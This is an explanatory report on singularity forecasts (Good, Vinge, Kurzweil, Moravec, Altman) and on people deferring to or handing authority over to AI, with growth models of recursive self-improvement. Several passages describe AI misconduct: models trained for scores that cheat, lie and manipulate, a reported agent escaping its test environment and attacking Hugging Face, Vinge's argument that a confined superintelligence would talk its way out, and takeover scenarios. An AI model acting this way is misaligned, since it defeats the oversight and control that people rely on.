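# Predictions of a technological singularity and of people voluntarily deferring to AI leadership

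## What a singularity and a handover to AI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or technical change more broadly, outruns people's ability to predict or direct it. Most current versions of the idea rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own successors, until one of those successors is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This prediction often comes with another, that people will choose to let such systems decide for them. Writers on the subject call the end point a handover (some write "handoff"), in which AI receives lasting authority over the direction of society.

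By late 2026 the word "handover" had spread from specialist forums to AI companies' public statements. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society, and urged his listeners to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

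### Three claims under one word

The term "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam drafted it in December 1957, after von Neumann's death that year, and the American Mathematical Society published it in 1958. Ulam (1957) recalls a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form.

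Both men would have recognized the mathematical sense of "singularity". The function 1/(T − t), for example, grows without limit as t nears T and has no value at T. Ulam gives no date or mechanism, and the passage does not mention machines. It also only summarizes a conversation, so it is weaker evidence that von Neumann made a prediction than later retellings imply.

By 2007, the word "singularity" had so many uses that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

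He associates the accelerating change school with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Technology helps to make more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, so it contains no singularity, and any "point" on it is a threshold that somebody chose.

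The event horizon is Vernor Vinge's version of the singularity, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for a hundred thousand years and have produced all its technology, so a future with something cleverer in it will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would need to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example doesn't fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will probably win.

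An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, whether in computers or through brain implants, the improved minds can design even better ones. Yudkowsky lists himself and the statistician I. J. Good as advocates of this idea. In the strong version, the process is like a nuclear chain reaction and sustains itself only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to about ten in total, including itself, and the chain dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone has more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until physical limits stop it.

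Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone describes 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong horizon claim. This one also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since faster and smarter designers would break the old trend.

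Even the core claims don't have to be true together. Human researchers could keep speeding up technology for centuries without building anything more intelligent than themselves. One generation of superhuman AI might baffle everyone but fail to design anything better than itself, which would be a prediction horizon without an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop might also run on a schedule that outsiders can forecast fairly well.

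Writers don't always keep these meanings separate. Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes an explosion, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and a few lines later a horizon, a point where our old models must be discarded. (Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, though Vinge quotes Ulam's much older sentence.) In 2026 the explosion meaning dominates. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay on the mood among AI developers in San Francisco, describes the expected singularity as AI systems each building the next until they become a superintelligence beyond human control. This description includes the loss of human control, which the feedback loop alone does not establish.

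### Four degrees of reliance

A finance ministry might use an AI to set its annual budget. At the lowest degree of reliance, the AI only gives advice. It forecasts tax revenue, proposes a spending limit for each department and explains its reasons. The minister can reject any of its proposals, and nothing takes effect until she signs and parliament votes. She may still be deferring to the AI, which means adopting its judgement instead of her own because she expects it to be better. If she signs draft after draft without reading them, the AI is in effect writing the budget, although she keeps all her legal powers.

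Delegation starts when the AI decides and acts while people keep the power to take the decision back. Suppose the AI's spending limits take effect after ten days unless the minister vetoes them. She can veto any limit within that time or reverse it later with a new order, and parliament can overrule both her and the AI. But if she does nothing, the AI's budget takes effect, whereas if the AI only gave advice, there would be no budget. Her veto is also a weak check unless she reviews the limits closely, and few ministers will read four thousand budget lines in ten days.

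The ministry may then move to delegation without routine review. The AI shifts money between departments all year, and officials examine a decision only when a hospital complains or an auditor finds something odd. The minister and parliament can still dismiss the system and run the budget themselves, provided someone at the ministry still knows how. Officials can cancel a payment that hasn't been made yet, but they will often learn of a bad one only after the money has gone.

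In a permanent handover, no minister, parliament or electorate can withdraw the AI's authority; only the AI could give it back. The result is lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. To make the handover permanent, the AI, or whatever protects its position, would have to be able to resist a government that had changed its mind. A constitutional clause would not be enough, since people amend constitutions and sometimes ignore them. This is one reason the debate is about the direction of a whole society and seldom about a single ministry.

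Public argument tends not to distinguish these degrees. In late 2026 the news outlet Axios, citing sources, reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), objects that people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they let it write their software. The phrase is broad enough to cover both that and the end of human self-government.

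Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view. In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls turning over governance to AI a terrible idea but has mixed feelings about AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a program from start to finish. He distinguishes decisions by subject, while the four degrees distinguish them by who can undo them. The budget shows why both distinctions are necessary, because dividing up public money is a task that an AI could do from start to finish and also a large part of governing.

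### Handover, takeover and drift

In a takeover, AI gains control against the will of the people it displaces, though the result can be the same as in a handover. At the ministry, the system would lock officials out of the payment network and go on paying whomever it chose. In the lectures collected as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, describes a larger scenario in which a swarm of AI models escapes control and tries to overthrow a government.

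In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI through many small delegations, without AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give it away. For example, a ministry might start by taking AI's advice, later keep only a veto over its decisions, and after fifteen years no longer review them at all. Each step saves money, and eventually the last official who could have drafted a budget retires. Ball describes a similar process in business in *The Silent Consensus*, the text of his Harvard lecture, published by OpenAI, which he presents as his own view and not necessarily the company's. In his account, managers stop intervening because human involvement only slows the firm down, competitors do the same, and people give up their primacy over commerce without ever being asked.

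"Voluntary" is therefore an ambiguous word here. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said that people share the silent consensus because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Teslo heard much the same from an employee of a large AI laboratory, who told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. No machine is coercing him, so by the usual definitions he would be taking part in a handover, even though he sees only one option. Deception is a harder case. If an AI gained its authority by lying about how it would use it, people never agreed to what they got, and the event counts as a takeover.

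### Alignment, handoverism and successionism

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match those its makers or users intend. Suppose the ministry trains its system to reduce the deficit and scores it on the published figure. The system may learn to move spending off the books, where the figure does not count it. It would then score well but be badly aligned. Christiano argues that current training methods generally have this fault, producing models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly. The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count. A system that does exactly what a corrupt minister intends is aligned with him, but with very few other people in the country.

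The case for handover depends on solving this problem. The essayist Scott Alexander, whose October 2026 defence of the idea is Teslo's starting point, separates two positions that critics often merge. He defines handoverism as the view that humans should put their own interests first and that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests well. He finds this plausible and describes five forms it could take. Successionism is the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or disregard their interests, and he regards it as very bad. Showing that AI rule would be a disaster for humans would defeat the handoverist's argument for it, but might not sway a successionist.

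Teslo, who opposes both, agrees that successionism does not seem popular, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She also quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humanity "a bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats such ideas as a way of coping with painful thoughts about AI risk, in which people recast humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. However, not everyone who speaks of inevitability is a successionist, since the laboratory employee Teslo mentions did so and plainly wanted humanity to survive.

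Critics define handoverism more strongly than Alexander does. Teslo uses the term to mean that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls it the belief that people should put an all-powerful AI in charge and give it the final say over where the species goes. An AI that runs the budget without routine review, but that parliament can dismiss, holds a position of control in Alexander's sense without having anything like the final say. How many people count as handoverists therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

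### Why neither prediction implies the other

This report covers two predictions. The first is that a singularity is coming, which now usually means an intelligence explosion. The second is that people will willingly defer to AI and eventually give it lasting authority.

An intelligence explosion could happen without any deference to AI, since the machines might seize power or people might keep them under control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whose proposal *Being Against Handoverism* discusses, wants to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that humans stay in charge. According to Mowshowitz, this scheme requires a cap on the rate of progress that Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz doubts that there is a stable middle way, and the only alternative he knows of that is less doomed than handoverism is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, the two predictions are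 closely linked in practice, but the link depends on facts about competition and control that somebody has to demonstrate.

Deference without a singularity is easier to picture. A ministry could hand control of its budget to a system no more capable than today's because the system costs less than economists, or because voters trust it more than they trust politicians. Ball's self-running firm needs AI that beats human competitors at business, but that AI doesn't have to redesign itself or become incomprehensible.

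One version of the singularity prediction, the strong event horizon claim, is that nobody can foresee anything a superhuman mind would do. This conflicts with the case for deferring to AI, because people who defer expect the AI's judgement to be better than their own. If the claim is true, they have no grounds for that expectation. A person who hands over power on reasoned grounds has to believe something weaker. They have to believe that they can know the outcome without understanding each step, much as a chess spectator can bet on the winner without following the moves, and that the AI will act in people's interests.

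## What Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and later proponents predicted

The British statistician Irving John Good made the first full argument for an intelligence explosion, which included a condition about how the machine would behave. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War and helped to build one of the earliest electronic computers.

### Good's docile machine

Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much would probably produce one with the intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce a baby Newton. People could teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point there would be "an explosive development in science".

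Good generalized the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". A machine that beat every engineer at designing machines could start the same chain even if it were hopeless at law or poetry, so the definition is stricter than the argument requires. Good also assumed that each machine would be able to design a better one, which researchers still dispute.

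Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage usually leave this out, and the quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it. The condition is also circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to stop it from deceiving them.

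Good expected people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even to love them. He thought that they "could even make useful political and economic suggestions" (quoted by Roanoke College). The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which Barrat connects to Good's worries about war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. People could still reject a machine's suggestions, but this would be hard if they needed the advice to survive.

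Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He later changed his mind about the benefits, his assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat. In biographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction", because he thought competition between countries would keep people from stopping a takeover by the machines.

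### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought a machine that intelligent would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

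Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent on its own, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He guessed that building on people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His proposals for encouraging this approach included letting teams of one person and one computer enter chess tournaments. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he gave up that hope because enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and because millions of years of evolution have disposed humans to deadly competition, which might not be true of a machine built from scratch.

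Three of the four routes depended on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

He also described how he might be wrong. A minority of researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever become conscious.

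The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using superhuman machines safely by confining them, either physically or with built-in rules. Vinge responded to the idea of physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being held by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the captors spend ten minutes composing a reply, the prisoner has about nineteen years to plan. Vinge argued that the prisoner would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, and that competitors would choose the unrestricted machine.

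The prison argument only works if the captors act on what the prisoner tells them. It therefore counts against taking a superior mind's advice as much as against relying on confinement, and it also applies to Good's docile machine.

Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity, even if they were terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He considered human extinction possible. At best, he thought, humans would become their own successors, and those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves" but no real control.

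### Kurzweil and the merger

Ray Kurzweil expects people to become the superintelligence themselves. He argues from accelerating technological change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns and set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He adds that success attracts more money and talent, which raises the rate of growth itself. When one technology reaches its limits, he argues, another takes over. His chart of computing power per dollar shows no obvious break from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. In a 2001 essay he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

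The chart is good evidence that engineers found a replacement four times, but it doesn't explain why they should find the next one on schedule. And it measures the price of computation, while the conclusion is about intelligence.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules give each judge two hours with every candidate, human or machine.

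The later date is when humans and computers "essentially merge", in the words of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect it to remote computers during the 2030s. Most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the skull, and there would be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". If he is right, people would not have to decide whether to defer to AI, because there would be no separate ruler to defer to.

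By Kurzweil's own dates, however, there would be years between 2029 and the merger when AI matched or surpassed people but was still separate from them, and people would be deciding during those years how much to hand over to it. Somebody would also have to own and run the remote computers. Some people would refuse the merger. Kurzweil calls them "mostly original substrate humans" and expects their enhanced neighbours to protect them, so they would still live under minds far beyond their own.

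Vinge had doubts about the merger even for people who chose it. He thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have for the person it once was.

### Machines as successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace people and saw little wrong with it. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999), he predicted robots with minds on the scale of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. They would do every job better and more cheaply, and for a while people would live in comfortable retirement on taxes from robot-run companies. But Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children and believed that people ought "to bow out when we can no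 longer contribute", a view close to what writers now call successionism. He also imagined a surgeon moving a patient's mind into a computer piece by piece, which might allow some people to continue alongside the machines.

Hugo de Garis spent the 1990s trying to evolve artificial brains in hardware. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, with trillions of trillions of times human ability. He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects whatever the risk, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. He thought the war would come late in the 21st century and kill billions, and he leaned towards the Cosmists himself.

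De Garis also rejected merging with machines as a solution. He argued that a speck of engineered matter in the brain could compute so much more than the rest of it that the result would be an artilect with some human tissue attached. A mother who upgraded her baby this way would, in his view, have lost the baby. If de Garis is right, humans would disappear in Kurzweil's merger just as they would in Moravec's succession, though perhaps without anyone noticing.

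### Claims that it has already begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's version of the singularity, nobody can foresee what comes after that point, but Altman made specific predictions. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

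In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman argues that AI has already begun to speed up its own development, with people still involved. Scientists told him that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers use these tools to build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expects a similar feedback loop in which robots build more robots and data centres. He thinks the change would feel manageable to people living through it, because "wonders become routine" and "the merge happens slowly". His predictions of smooth exponential progress and a merger between people and AI are close to Kurzweil's.

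Altman gives people a larger role than Vinge or Moravec did. In his account, people would set the "broad bounds" within which everyone uses superintelligence, and they would keep finding work for one another because they care about other people and not much about machines. That preference is a reason to expect human company to stay valuable, but it doesn't show that humans would stay in charge.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk had declared in January that the singularity had begun, and he repeated the claim in reply to a post that mentioned the attack. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and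 could sustain itself. The OpenAI models were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, Kurzweil's merger, a future that nobody can foresee, and Good's machine, and found that the world of mid-2026 met none of them. He noted that a human had launched the agents behind the Hugging Face attack without the usual safeguards, and argued that a physical firewall would have stopped them. The attack is therefore weak evidence for Vinge's claim that confinement cannot work, though it shows that a system can get out without thinking a million times faster than the people confining it.

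New evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the result a day later. Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Alpöge chose the approach but said that Claude "outpaced" him. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

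Two days later Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the coming year would have great consequences. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he thinks that intelligence no longer limits the models and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He rejects handing society over to superintelligence and wants everyone to have more agency, but he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than they are. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who objected that Wang gave no hint of what the alternative might be.

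On the same day, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," and welcomed everyone to the singularity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

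Musk is wrong by Good's definition, because one proof, even one this important, falls far short of all intellectual activities. LeCun's test may be stricter than Good's, since it includes driving and Good's doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes a better case for alarm. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI, the one skill that Good's chain needs. But a computer can check a proof in full, while finding out whether a new AI is better takes expensive training runs and benchmarks that people argue over.

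### How the dates have held up

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | $1,000 computer with a brain's processing power by 2030 | Happened early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open; Musk says it is here, LeCun disagrees |
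| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer with a brain's processing power by 2019 | Did not happen, by his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity and merger around 2045 | Not yet due |
| Altman, 2025 | AI that finds novel insights in 2026 | Happened, if a proof found with a mathematician counts |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks, possibly in 2027 | Not yet due |
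| Musk, January 2026 | The singularity has begun | Nobody can check it without a definition |
| Wang, November 2026 | Superintelligence is arriving | Too recent to judge |

Good called his prediction only "more probable than not", and a forecaster who says that should expect to be wrong fairly often, so his miss counts against him less than it might seem. Vinge gave two deadlines in his essay. In the abstract, he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023, but the window he committed himself to has four years left.

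Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated much the same hardware trend, and their forecasts differed mainly because they made different guesses about the brain's computing power. In 2018 a graphics card with a list price of about $1,000 could do some 13 trillion standard calculations a second. That exceeded Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion for the brain, so his forecast came true twelve years early. It fell short of Kurzweil's estimate of 20 million billion by a factor of about 1,500, or under 200 if you count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

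Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of progress. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge's announcement they still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

### The comparison with religion

The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in 2008, and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was the rapture for nerds. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued at length that such predictions resemble religious ones in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers and found that both groups were unhappy with the present world, expected a new one, and promised people better bodies to live in it.

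The proponents themselves used plenty of religious language. Vinge writes of immortality and "benevolent gods", and he closes by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension.

The usual reply is that an argument's resemblance to a creed doesn't refute it. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted a universe with a beginning because it sounded like Genesis. Observations settled the matter regardless of what Lemaître believed. Kurzweil says he began studying technology trends only to time his inventions, not to find a substitute for religion. The premises of Good's argument don't involve salvation, and engineers can test them.

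The reply covers only the factual prediction. Moravec's view that people ought to bow out is a moral claim, which no trend in computing can support. The comparison may also help explain why people believe the factual prediction on thin evidence, and researchers can examine whether it does. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. If hope of personal rescue were driving the forecasts, the dates should cluster just within the forecasters' life expectancies, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.

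## Whether self-improving AI would lead to runaway growth

Good's argument assumes that each machine can design a better one. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split this assumption into premises that people can dispute separately. Even if they all hold, the speed of the process depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances. Researchers have tried to estimate this from past progress and, now that AI does some of the research, to observe it directly.

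### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades, and concludes that there will be AI++ within centuries. Each premise assumes the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

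The proviso makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If every government banned the research, all three premises could be true and AI++ might still never arrive. Vinge's further claim that competition makes a ban hopeless needs separate support.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it too. If other methods failed, they could copy a brain neuron by neuron. Some philosophers doubt that such a copy would be conscious, but for this argument it only has to be able to do research.

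The second premise depends on how people build human-level AI. Chalmers thinks they will use an "extendible" method, one that gives better results when somebody improves it or applies more of it. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, whereas developers can extend the training of a neural network by adding data and chips. A sceptic can reply that a system that learns from human writing may level off near human ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero got past human level at chess by playing against itself, but the rules of chess gave it a definite result for every game. That kind of check is also available in mathematics but not in political judgement.

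The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth machine is about 107 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite series of machines ends up less than 22% above its starting point. Chalmers expects the gains to hold up because small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, the average person of Alan Turing's day designed nothing comparable to his computer.

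David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this is far too little evidence. A comparison between Turing and his neighbours is evidence about one moment in the history of research, not about the fiftieth round of self-improvement, when designers have used up the easy discoveries. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that growth that keeps accelerating over several orders of magnitude is rare, so anybody who predicts it needs strong evidence. Tom Davidson had described a large exception in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the world economy, which took many centuries to double in ancient times and about 25 years in the twentieth century. This example gives Davidson limited support, because the acceleration stopped some decades ago and economists disagree about whether the ancient data show a smooth curve or a few separate jumps.

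Thorstad also argues that improvements in computing produce smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues had found that chess programs, Go programs and weather forecasts improve by roughly equal steps each time computing power is multiplied by the same amount. But this evidence depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are built so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and nobody has shown whether rating points or odds are the right measure of intelligence.

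His remaining objections are that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that chips run into limits of size and energy. All three involve quantities that people can estimate.

### A growth law with three outcomes

A simple equation captures what the two philosophers disagree about:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the system's ability to improve AI, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

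| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no value |

With p = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)², which reaches 4 after four years. The system keeps improving, but the first doubling takes 1.7 years and the second takes 2.3. With p = 1, the solution is the exponential e^(t/2), and every doubling takes 1.4 years. With p = 1.5, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/4)². Each doubling then takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense that von Neumann and Ulam knew.

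All three curves describe a machine that improves itself, and they look almost the same for the first year. In this model, self-improvement leads to runaway growth only when p is above 1.

The equation must stop being true before year 4, because no physical quantity can become infinite. A computer has a finite number of chips, each chip does a finite number of operations per second, and an experiment takes some minimum time. But for as long as the equation holds, high levels arrive almost as soon as moderate ones. The p = 1.5 system passes 100 after 3.6 years and a million less than five months later. So if p is above 1, the final level depends on where the physical limits are, and people have very little time to react near the end. The equation does not specify those limits, which could be a million times human ability or only three times.

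### Returns to research

Researchers estimate p indirectly, through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computing power.

As long as people do the research, even a high r doesn't make progress accelerate. Suppose r is 2 and the staff stays the same size. Cumulative effort doubles after one year, again after two more and again after four more. Software improves fourfold with each doubling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

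Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes four times as efficient, the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort needs twice as much work, which four times as many researchers finish in half the time. Progress speeds up in this way whenever r is above 1. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, and the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows down.

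If efficiency A equals C^r, where C is cumulative effort, and effort per year is proportional to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2 − 1/r), so the exponent p in the growth law is 2 − 1/r. The three columns of the table, p = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, correspond to r = 2/3, 1 and 2.

This also weakens Thorstad's point about ideas. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But over that period density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of around 5. Chips would still have passed the test easily, even though ideas got much harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of about 0.3, which fails the test badly. Whether AI software resembles chips or the general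 economy is an empirical question.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, all with wide error bars. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on this work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that r for AI software is more likely than not above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

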